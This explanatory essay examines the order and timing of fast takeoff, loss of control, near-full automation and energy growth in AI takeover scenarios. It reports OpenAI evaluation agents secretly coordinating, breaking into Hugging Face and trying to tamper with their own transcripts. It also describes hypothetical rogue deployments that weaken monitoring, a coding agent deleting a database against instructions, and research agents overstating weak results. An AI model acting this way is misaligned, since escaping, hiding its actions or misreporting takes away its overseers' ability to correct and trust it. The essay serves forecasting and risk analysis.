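# The order of fast takeoff, loss of control, near-full automation and rising energy use in AI takeover scenarios

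## The four milestones and what it means to order them

An AI takeover is a sudden or gradual process in which artificial intelligence systems come to hold the power that people and their institutions hold today. Forecasters and AI researchers write scenarios of how one might happen, and four events recur in them: AI capability rises very fast, people lose the ability to correct or stop the systems, AI and robots become able to do nearly all paid work, and the world's energy use climbs steeply.

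A reader raised the question of their order in a comment on *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023. In it, three forecasters (Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch) estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs and when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as now. The reader noticed that Kokotajlo seemed to leave four years between the two and asked what would take that long. The reader had expected fast takeoff, the death of all humans and 99% automation to happen at around the same time, probably in that order, with the rise in energy use soon after.

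Losing control of AI could lead to human extinction, but people could also survive it, so it is more useful to estimate the date of losing control than the date of extinction.

### The four events

Takeoff is the period when AI goes from matching the best human AI researchers to far exceeding people in nearly all cognitive work. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less. The usual mechanism is AI that does AI research and so helps build better successors. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the older term "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that produces years' worth of advances in months or less. An engineer inside a leading company would see AI systems choose and run experiments and train a successor that outclassed a model only weeks old. Someone outside might see very little, because companies use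 such systems internally first.

Loss of control is the state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that matter, whether or not anyone has noticed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two routes to it. AI systems may actively undermine the measures meant to restrain them, or people may passively cede control. In the active case, an operator might revoke a system's access and then find copies running on machines that nobody can locate. In the passive case, a government might leave its systems on because switching them off would also stop payments and food deliveries. Experts have not agreed on one definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the existing ones in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* and found, among other differences, that some leave open the chance of regaining control while others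 require that no clear path back exists. A related idea is Kokotajlo's "point of no return", the moment at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, which can come before any visible takeover.

Near-full automation means that AI and robots can do at least about 99% of the tasks people are paid for. What an observer would see depends greatly on whether those tasks include physical work. If physical work is excluded, an observer might see an accountancy firm close its offices and serve its clients exactly as before. If it is included, the observer should also see machines that rewire old houses, lift patients out of bed and repair one another.

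A convenient threshold for the rise in energy use is the first doubling of total energy production from its level at the start of the transition. Observers would see new power stations, solar fields and transmission lines being built before the doubling appeared in annual statistics. One commenter on *AI Timelines* estimated that the most recent doubling of world energy use took 40 years, from 1978 to 2018. Though rough, this estimate gives a sense of what a doubling in a few years would involve. The thousandfold increase in the dialogue's question is about ten doublings, so a forecaster can consistently expect the first doubling soon and the thousandfold rise much later.

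### Three dates for each event

Each of these events can be dated to when the capability first exists, when it is widely used or otherwise in force, or when an outsider could first measure the effect.

| Event | Capability | Deployment | Measurable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | AI could do the work of the best AI researchers | Companies hand most of their research to AI | New models improve at several times the old pace |
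| Loss of control | AI systems could defeat attempts to correct, stop or replace them | Such attempts would in fact fail, through resistance or dependence | Somebody tries, fails, and others learn of it |
| Near-full automation | AI and robots could do 99% of paid tasks at acceptable cost | AI and robots do those tasks | Employment, wages and output shift |
| Energy rise | Engineers or machines could build enough extra supply to double production | The new plants run | Energy statistics show twice the starting level |

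AI research already shows how far apart these dates can be. On capability, Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the best systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days. On deployment, they cite Anthropic's figures: the AI share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and AI went from doing 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 to 26% in August, counting only work that people supervised loosely. Yet they judge that the productivity gains are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. One person could therefore correctly say that the automation of AI research is well under way, and another that it has not yet had the effect people worry about.

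The capability date is often the hardest to find, because it depends on the result of a test that nobody runs. Writing on Planned Obsolescence in 2026, Cotra (now at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do) defines full automation of AI research as the point at which progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% if the leading company fired all its technical staff. She thinks people would not easily notice a much earlier stage, at which AI could just barely keep research moving without humans, because nobody hands over their research to a system that can barely do it. She writes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

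How a milestone is defined can also reverse the order of two events. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI and robots become able to do 99% of paid tasks in year 3 of some transition, that people lose the ability to stop the systems in year 5, and that AI and robots actually do 99% of the tasks in year 9. The forecaster who dates automation by capability will say that it comes before loss of control, while the one who dates it by deployment will say that it comes after. They may not realize for a long time that they disagree only about the definition of automation.

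Something like this happened in the exchange about the missing four years. Another commenter replied that the forecast concerned jobs that AI could automate, not jobs it had automated. Kokotajlo then split the question into four: AI can do 99% of the remote tasks of 2023; it can do 99% of all the tasks of 2023; it actually does 99% of them; and it can overpower people. (Using the tasks of 2023 keeps the standard fixed as jobs change.) A claim that "automation" comes before or after "takeover" has no clear meaning until the speaker specifies which meanings they intend from a list like this.

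Loss of control poses an extra difficulty because the AI systems may interfere with its measurement. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation on cyber evaluations, coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This fell well short of a general loss of control, but if AI systems can edit the record, people may not discover a loss of control until some unknown time after it happens.

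### Order and gap

A forecaster may feel nearly certain which event comes first and have no idea whether the second follows a month or a decade later. The order matters less as the gap shrinks, because people can do very little with only a week's warning of the second event.

Published forecasts mostly give medians. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The gap between two events' medians can be far from the expected wait between them, as a small invented example shows.

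Let event A fall in 2029, 2031 or 2040, with equal probability. Whenever A happens, B follows after 1 year with probability 0.6 or after 10 years with probability 0.4. The median for A is 2031. For B there are six combinations, two of which land on the same year:

| Year of B | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| 2032 | 20% | 40% |
| 2039 | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| 2041 | 33.3% | 86.7% |
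| 2050 | 13.3% | 100% |

The running total passes 50% in 2039, so that is B's median. The medians of A and B are eight years apart, but the median gap is 1 year, because B follows A after a single year in 60% of cases. The two figures differ because either a late A or a slow follow-up is enough to push B past the middle of the range. The difference between two means, unlike the difference between two medians, always equals the mean gap. The mean date of A is about 2033.3 and that of B about 2037.9, and the difference of 4.6 years is exactly the mean gap (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10).

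Real forecasts show the same effect. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave medians about two to three years apart for full automation of AI research and for AI that beats all humans on the job. But he added that "the difference between medians is bigger than the median difference between milestones," and that if he saw the first milestone, he would expect the second probably within a year.

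Medians can even mislead about which event is more likely to come first. For example, there might be three equally likely futures. In the first, A happens in 2031 and B in 2030; in the second, A happens in 2032 and B in 2040; in the third, A happens in 2050 and B in 2049. The median is 2032 for A and 2040 for B, but B comes first in two of the three futures. A better way to learn what a forecaster thinks is to ask how likely A is to come before B, and how long B would take to follow if A happened today.

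### What turns on the order

How much harm a set of technologies does can depend heavily on which arrives first. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that a dangerous capability is easier to manage if the means of countering it already exist. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

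The most practical consequence of the order of the four milestones is where warning signs appear. If fast takeoff comes first, the earliest signs will appear inside a handful of AI companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose tracking capability evaluations as leading indicators, along with how many researchers the companies have, how those researchers spend their time, how each company divides its computing power, and what share of its research spending goes to capital. It makes sense to track company activity as well as evaluations, because a benchmark score helps show when AI reaches a capability but may reveal little about its deployment. At present, governments could not rely on these signals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists real-time indicators of rapid capability gains among the things the field lacks, and Chan, Winter and colleagues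 find that current mandatory reporting either covers internal use poorly or does not specify which indicators to report.

Economic and energy statistics are much better established, but whether they are enough depends entirely on the order of the milestones. If mass automation and a surge in energy use come years before people lose control, employment, output and electricity figures would provide ample warning, and a legislature could sensibly write a law that takes effect when one of them passes a set threshold. If they come afterwards, the same law would take effect when nobody had the power to enforce it. The choice of date matters here too. Unemployment and energy figures record effects, so a law triggered by them takes effect at the last of the three dates.

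The order of the milestones bears on the "evidence dilemma" described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The harm from waiting depends partly on the order. If conclusive data can only arrive after it is too late to use them, waiting for them amounts to deciding not to act. Chan, Winter and colleagues have a related concern, that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so they want preparations made in advance and activated as evidence comes in.

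The order also determines how much bargaining power people would have in a contest over control. While mines, chip factories and power stations need human workers, those workers can refuse to work, and an AI system trying to keep running has a reason to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative. A self-sufficient AI would have no such reason. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, discuss AI systems that could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks such systems are nearly imminent, while Lee thinks they might never exist. If Lee is right, AI systems would still depend on human workers whenever the contest took place.

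## How fast AI could improve once it does AI research

If AI improves explosively once it takes over AI research, fast takeoff could come well before mass automation or a surge in energy use. If it improves gradually, the rest of the economy has more time to keep up. The speed depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces even better AI.

### Measures of takeoff speed

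In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output, the total value of what the world produces, doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would require growth of about 19% a year for four years, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

In 2023 work for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson instead estimated the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them as well as a human professional. This measures capability rather than deployment, so a company that kept a rapidly improving system to itself could go from the first level to the second while economic output barely changed. Christiano thought this unlikely because he expected weaker AI to transform the economy first.

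Davidson gave the following probabilities, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. He called them "very much in flux", and they are now mostly of historical interest.

| Length of takeoff | Starting at 20% of all cognitive tasks | Starting at 20% of AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | no figure given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
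| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The right-hand column shows slower takeoffs because he expected AI to automate AI research before most other work, which starts the clock earlier.

These numbers depend on how much effective compute must increase and how fast it grows. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.) Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than 5-fold a year during this period, and could grow 100-fold. A 10,000-fold increase would take 5.7 years at 5-fold a year and two years at 100-fold. A takeoff of under a year would therefore need either a much smaller increase in effective compute or even faster growth.

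The gap could well be smaller. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and perhaps no amount of training would get a chimpanzee to do 20% of human work. But AI has unusual strengths, such as memorizing huge amounts of information, and these might let it do 20% of this work long before it could do the rest.

Davidson's interval ends when AI matches human professionals. He thought AI would then probably take less than a year to far surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks, unless people chose to go slower. Someone who accepts his three-year median for the interval can therefore still expect a fast takeoff if they count takeoff as starting only when AI matches the best AI researchers.

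### The feedback loop

A simple model shows what determines whether the loop speeds up. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Once AI does the research, better software increases research effort because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. Suppose this effort is proportional to S.

Two numbers then matter. The return to effort, a, says how much extra effort helps: doubling effort multiplies the growth rate of S by 2^a. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The other number, b, measures how much harder ideas get: each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^b. Putting these together, and choosing units so that S starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 1:

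growth rate of S = S^a × S^(−b) = S^(a − b)

Each doubling of S then takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before.

| | Accelerating case: a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | Slowing case: a = 0.6, b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Time for ten doublings, compared with the first doubling | 7.5 | 16.7 |

In the accelerating case, the software is about a thousand times better after ten doublings, and the next doubling takes half as long as the first. In the model, S reaches infinity after about 15 times the length of the first doubling, but some limit the model leaves out would stop the growth before then. In the slowing case, progress continues forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

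In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labor and training compute. They point out that automating all AI research does not guarantee this, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Ideas have become harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research effort.

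But takeoff can be fast even without self-sustaining acceleration. When a company switches from human to AI researchers, its research effort could jump because it can run so many copies. Suppose software has been doubling every eight months and effort suddenly rises 30-fold. With a = 0.6, the growth rate rises by a factor of 30^0.6, or about 7.7. Even in the slowing case, software then doubles about 7.6 times in the first year, which would have taken about five years at the old pace of 1.5 doublings a year. In the accelerating case, it doubles about 23 times in the first year.

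### The limit set by computing power

These figures assume that a company with 30 times as many researchers has 30 times the research effort. But researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models, and adding AI researchers doesn't give the company more chips for those tests.

How much this matters depends on how well labor can substitute for computing power. For example, a clever researcher might get the same information from a smaller experiment, or avoid a useless one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input easily replaces another and low when both are needed. The next table shows an invented company where labor and computing power start out equally important and only labor increases.

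| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 30 times the labor | Resulting pace of progress (a = 0.6) | Effort with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 times | 4.1 times | 266 times |
| 1 | 5.5 times | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |

Adding labor can at most double this company's research effort if the elasticity is 0.5, but there is no such limit if the elasticity is 2.

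Nobody knows the real number. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from variation in the relative prices of labor and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and computing power. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

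Company spending shows that experiments are a large part of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The estimate doesn't show how much a larger or better research staff could have done with fewer chips.

Fixed computing power could also limit progress because some improvements in algorithms only help in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a ceiling set by the size of the training run. In that case, AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

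On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel raised a historical version of the objection. Many researchers were trying to get models to reason in 2022, yet the methods that worked arrived only when vast computing power was available. If intelligence could replace computing power, he asked, why didn't they succeed earlier? Greenblatt replied that they would have gone faster if they could have run each experiment as soon as they thought of it, without bugs. Plentiful computing power also lets researchers succeed despite mistakes, such as badly chosen training settings. If he is right, some of the apparent need for computing power reflects a shortage of careful labor. This makes a higher elasticity more plausible, though it doesn't establish how high.

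### Why AI research would come early

There are three main reasons to expect AI to automate AI research before most other work.

AI research is digital, so AI can do it without robots, and the company that builds a system can start using it immediately. Davidson expected AI to be deployed sooner in AI research than elsewhere, partly because he expected regulation to affect AI research less.

Much of AI research is also easy to check. If the goal is to train a model to a given level of accuracy in half the time, a program can measure the result, and researchers can see when they are partway there. Greenblatt contrasts this with mathematics, where it is often hard to tell whether a proof is close. He adds that a team can usually combine several machine learning improvements without one spoiling another.

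Finally, AI companies deliberately train their systems to do AI research. A company can make thousands of small exercises, such as training a tiny model faster or finding a bug planted in code, and reward its AI for doing well. AI companies give few other professions this much attention when they decide what to teach their systems.

Greenblatt thinks the hardest part of AI research to check is deciding what to do in very large experiments, because a company gets few attempts at them. He expects the transfer of skills from smaller exercises to be good enough "but not amazing".

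If AI's gains on some tasks don't carry over to others, AI might speed up some parts of research while the rest limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". For example, suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI eliminates the computing power needed for one, the total falls by half, then stays there until AI can improve the other. The researchers also warn that AI might rapidly get better at optimizing algorithms, mathematics and coding without improving much at work that is harder to check. Progress would accelerate, but this wouldn't count as a takeoff unless the improvement spread to nearly all cognitive work.

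### Five years of progress in one

Greenblatt's median estimate is that fully automated AI research would produce four or five years of AI progress in a single year. He says five years of progress is roughly the jump from GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026.

Making five years of AI progress in one year would take more than five years' worth of better algorithms, because computing power would grow less in that year than it normally does in five. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and Greenblatt thinks Mythos took slightly more than 1,000 times as many. He estimates that five years of overall progress would require about eight years of algorithmic progress. At one doubling every eight months, that is 12 doublings, all within one year. The worked example gave 7.6 doublings in the slowing case and 23 in the accelerating case,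 so his estimate is possible on those assumptions. But both figures were calculated without the limit on computing power. With an elasticity as low as 0.5, that limit would keep progress far below 12 doublings.

Another of Patel's objections is that AI has improved so much because companies paid human experts to supply examples and design training exercises. He doubts that anyone could have made GPT-3.5 good at coding without this material, and he thinks AI would need something similar to learn how to run a chip factory or get a bill through Congress. Greenblatt answered that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data, and that better knowledge of which exercises to build has mattered more than hiring more experts. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. He is right that something can be important even if it accounts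 for a small share of spending. To get better evidence, he and a student, Jerry Han, are training models with old algorithms on new data, and with new algorithms on old data. This should help separate the effects of data and algorithms, but it won't isolate the contribution of paid experts, because much of the newer data is better filtered text from the internet.

Patel also doubts that AI will come up with really new ideas. He said it has found impressive counterexamples in mathematics but has done nothing comparable to inventing group theory. He suspects that researchers will have used up the easy ideas in AI by 2030. Greenblatt thinks AI research depends less than mathematics does on deep abstractions, and more on good intuition about many small details. Scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size and data, were an important discovery, but he points out that they are quick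 to explain.

The biggest disagreement is about how well skills from checkable tasks carry over to tasks like managing Google or persuading a president. Patel notes that very smart people are often ineffective in fields they don't know. Greenblatt answers that companies can train AI to learn new fields quickly. He says current AI can understand a large body of code in an hour about as well as a person can after a few weeks, but not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Takeoff depends heavily on how fast AI closes that gap.

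### How much AI speeds up research now

The most direct measure of automation is the R&D Automation Index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The 26% figure for August 2026 comes from this index. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company sampled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude, Anthropic's AI, then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

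The 26% is the work that Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude at least collaborates on over 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts under close direction. Claude does none of the work with full autonomy. One obvious weakness is that Anthropic's own AI supplies the ratings.

Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up come to take most of the total time. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

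Estimates of the actual speed-up have been rising. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's figure was at least 1.5 times the earlier pace in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times for the smaller Haiku 5.5. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the speed-up at roughly 2 times.

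METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. They examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

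This estimate is probably the best public evidence so far, but it is not very solid. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The benchmarks mostly cover tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate improvement on messier work. METR acknowledges that progress may also have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help other companies go faster, as ETV Bharat reports in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development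 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Employees using the best internal model reported far larger effects, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, since people answered informal polls with little thought, and making one person faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions.

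A doubling of pace does not mean that the loop now sustains itself, and Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close it is. They estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, which implies that a and b are about equal, on the border between the accelerating and slowing cases. They also estimate how strongly better software raises scores on the Epoch index. The remaining unknown is how much each extra point on the index increases the amount of research done. By their estimates, the loop sustains itself if that increase is at least 15%.

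To estimate how much each point has added so far, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The engineers probably overestimated, so the true figure may be lower. But the authors think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

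At 9% per point, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself without more people and chips. It still amplifies progress. Each 1% improvement in software eventually leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is therefore compatible with a loop that would run down on its own. The numbers are too rough for their close agreement to mean much.

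An experiment on open-ended research suggests what AI still lacks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional computing power for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as they would conference submissions.

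The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested reasonable ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half their usage budget left. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. The team repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

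Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that AI had written them, and AI companies have since released stronger models. Still, the results are consistent with Anthropic's staff telling METR that research there advances mainly through people working with AI help. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

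## What counts as losing control, and when it happens

As AI takes over more of the research at an AI company, the staff may find it harder to know whether they could still overrule it. Whether they have lost control also depends on the definition, because writers on AI use "loss of control" for at least five different situations, which could begin years apart.

### Five meanings of losing control

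People can lose control of AI systems without any outward sign. Suppose AI systems write a company's code, guard its networks and train its next models, and would quietly undo any correction that conflicted with their goals. People have already lost control of these systems, even if everything looks normal because nobody has tried to correct them lately.

In a different situation, an AI has an overpowering capability but hasn't used it. It could defeat all human opposition, but its goals may give it no reason to, or it may do better by waiting.

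In an open takeover, AI systems visibly hold power against human opposition. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026), Christiano defines takeover more broadly, as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth in place of humans. This definition would include a takeover that nobody objected to. He thinks the chance of a takeover is roughly even if AI companies build as fast as they can. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. The two figures are hard to compare because the first assumes companies build at full speed and the second covers a fixed period.

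AI systems could also become self-sufficient, meaning that they no longer need people to survive. This is different from people losing control of them, because people might keep full control of a self-sufficient system, or lose control of a system that still needs them to run its power stations.

Finally, human influence could shrink through many small acts of delegation, with no single event marking the loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats a gradual loss as more likely than an instantaneous one.

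The time between these situations could be very short or very long. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that by early 2027 AI agents will probably be capable of setting up a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. They might then recruit more capable successors, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its operations. Once governments and armed forces depended on those systems, the agents could seize power openly. She gives no dates for the later steps. A fast takeoff might compress them into months, but governments could easily take years to become that dependent.

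Some of the five situations might never arise. A well-aligned AI might never use its ability to overpower humans, and an AI that already gets what it wants has no need to take over openly. Self-sufficient AI might also never exist.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day* (2020) that the date to worry about is when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That date might come years before any AI holds political power, and before milestones such as a four-year doubling of world output or the deployment of superhuman AI.

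In one of his examples, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it isolated. But nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will soon release their own versions. There isn't enough time to persuade them not to. Conquering the world might take the AI systems years, but people have already lost their chance to prevent it. The company can still switch off its own system, so the point of no return can come before loss of control as well as before takeover. (His other examples involve much weaker AI that makes political action impossible.)

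People might also lose control of important AI systems before the point of no return, while they still have a good chance of regaining control.

The idea is useful because it directs attention to the time when action can still help. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about climate change, where the effects come long after the decisions that cause them.

The point of no return is hard to date. Kokotajlo accepts that people may lose influence over several years, and that this may already have begun. Suppose the best available policies would cut the chance of a takeover by 30 percentage points if governments adopted them in 2027, 24 in 2028, 14 in 2029 and 3 in 2030. By 2029, people would have lost more than half of the ability they had in 2027 to reduce the risk, and by 2030 they would have lost nine-tenths of it, so either year could reasonably be called the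 point of no return.

The date of losing control also depends on whose ability to make a difference is being considered. Kokotajlo's original wording refers to "we AI risk reducers", a fairly small group. A government that took little interest in AI risk in 2028 might still have the power to stop AI development, even if nobody in that group could persuade it to. For ordering the four milestones, the more useful date is when no realistic human effort would make much difference.

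### Two other definitions

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The holder could be a company, a state or an AI. Bostrom suggests that the United States may have had such an advantage, or been close to one, in the late 1940s, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, although it did not use its monopoly to take over the world.

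A decisive strategic advantage, which concerns who would win a contest, is therefore close to an overpowering capability. The point of no return depends instead on what people can still change. In Kokotajlo's example of the isolated AI, people run out of options before any AI is able to dominate the world.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as cases where nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems, and where people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all (quoted in Gruetzemacher 2026, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*). The 2025 edition required that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues complained that this left it unclear whether a very costly recovery counted, and the new wording makes clear that it does. Bengio and colleagues mostly discuss the active route to loss of control, not the passive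 one.

Other definitions are much broader. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this arguably already covers an AI that cheats on a test, and a coding system that deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. Everyday usage is broader still. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project, logged over 300 cases in July 2026, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The count is based on users' posts on X, so it also depends on how many people use AI agents and how many of them complain.

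Stix and colleagues suggest grading loss of control by the harm it does. They call an event a "deviation" if it causes less than about $1.4 billion of economic damage, "bounded" if it causes more but people can still contain it, and "strict" if it leads to human extinction. This helps governments rank threats, but they can't use it to tell when a hidden loss of control happened, because the damage may come years later.

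### Four difficult cases

The definitions give different answers in cases that could plausibly arise.

| Case | People can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI | Point of no return | Decisive strategic advantage for the AI | 2026 safety report definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company trusts a misaligned model to train its successor | Not while an attempt to stop it would work | Possibly passed | Not yet | Not yet met |
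| A model could overpower everyone, but is well aligned and accepts correction | No | Probably not passed | Yes | Not met |
| A government could switch a system off, but only by wrecking its economy | Yes, if it has no cheaper way to correct or replace the system | Depends on whether it would ever pay the price | Not necessarily | Met, if nobody can steer the system in other ways |
| A system escapes and people then contain it | Only for one system, for a while | Not passed | No | Not met, unless recovery is extremely costly |

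The company in the first case has a working off switch and no apparent reason to use it. It keeps control, in the sense that it could stop the model if it tried, until the model or one of its successors can prevent this. But even before then, the company may have lost its real chance of avoiding that outcome, because each model could help hide the next one's flaws and the company might never get the evidence that would make it act.

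To outside observers, a well-aligned model that accepts correction would look the same as a misaligned one that accepts it while waiting for a better opportunity. Even with the aligned model, people are in control only because it cooperates. If it refused correction but used its power to benefit people, they would have lost control without being harmed. Stix and colleagues leave good outcomes out of their study, but a definition of loss of control based on the ability to correct or stop AI has to include cases like this.

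The government's position depends on what it knows about the danger as well as on the cost of a shutdown. It might refuse to lose a tenth of national income over a vague suspicion, yet accept a far greater loss if convinced that the alternative was extinction. Gruetzemacher calls it an accidental loss of control when a society has become too dependent on AI systems to agree to shut them off. He recommends protecting food supplies, drug supplies and electricity so that an emergency shutdown would do less damage. A country could regain some control this way without changing the AI.

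The escape case depends largely on whether people have actually contained the system. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI from removing the threat, because the AI might leave dormant copies on other machines. People might relax their restrictions and later find that the escape had continued through those copies.

### What happened in 2026

The best real-world test of these definitions so far is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI did not authorize the break-in and took a long time to understand what was happening. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

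| Date | Event | Time before the July 19 alert |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first known unauthorized message for other agents | 68 days |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | About 7 weeks |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to suspicious activity, but they let the evaluation continue | 22 days |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 8 days |
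| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation | 0 days |

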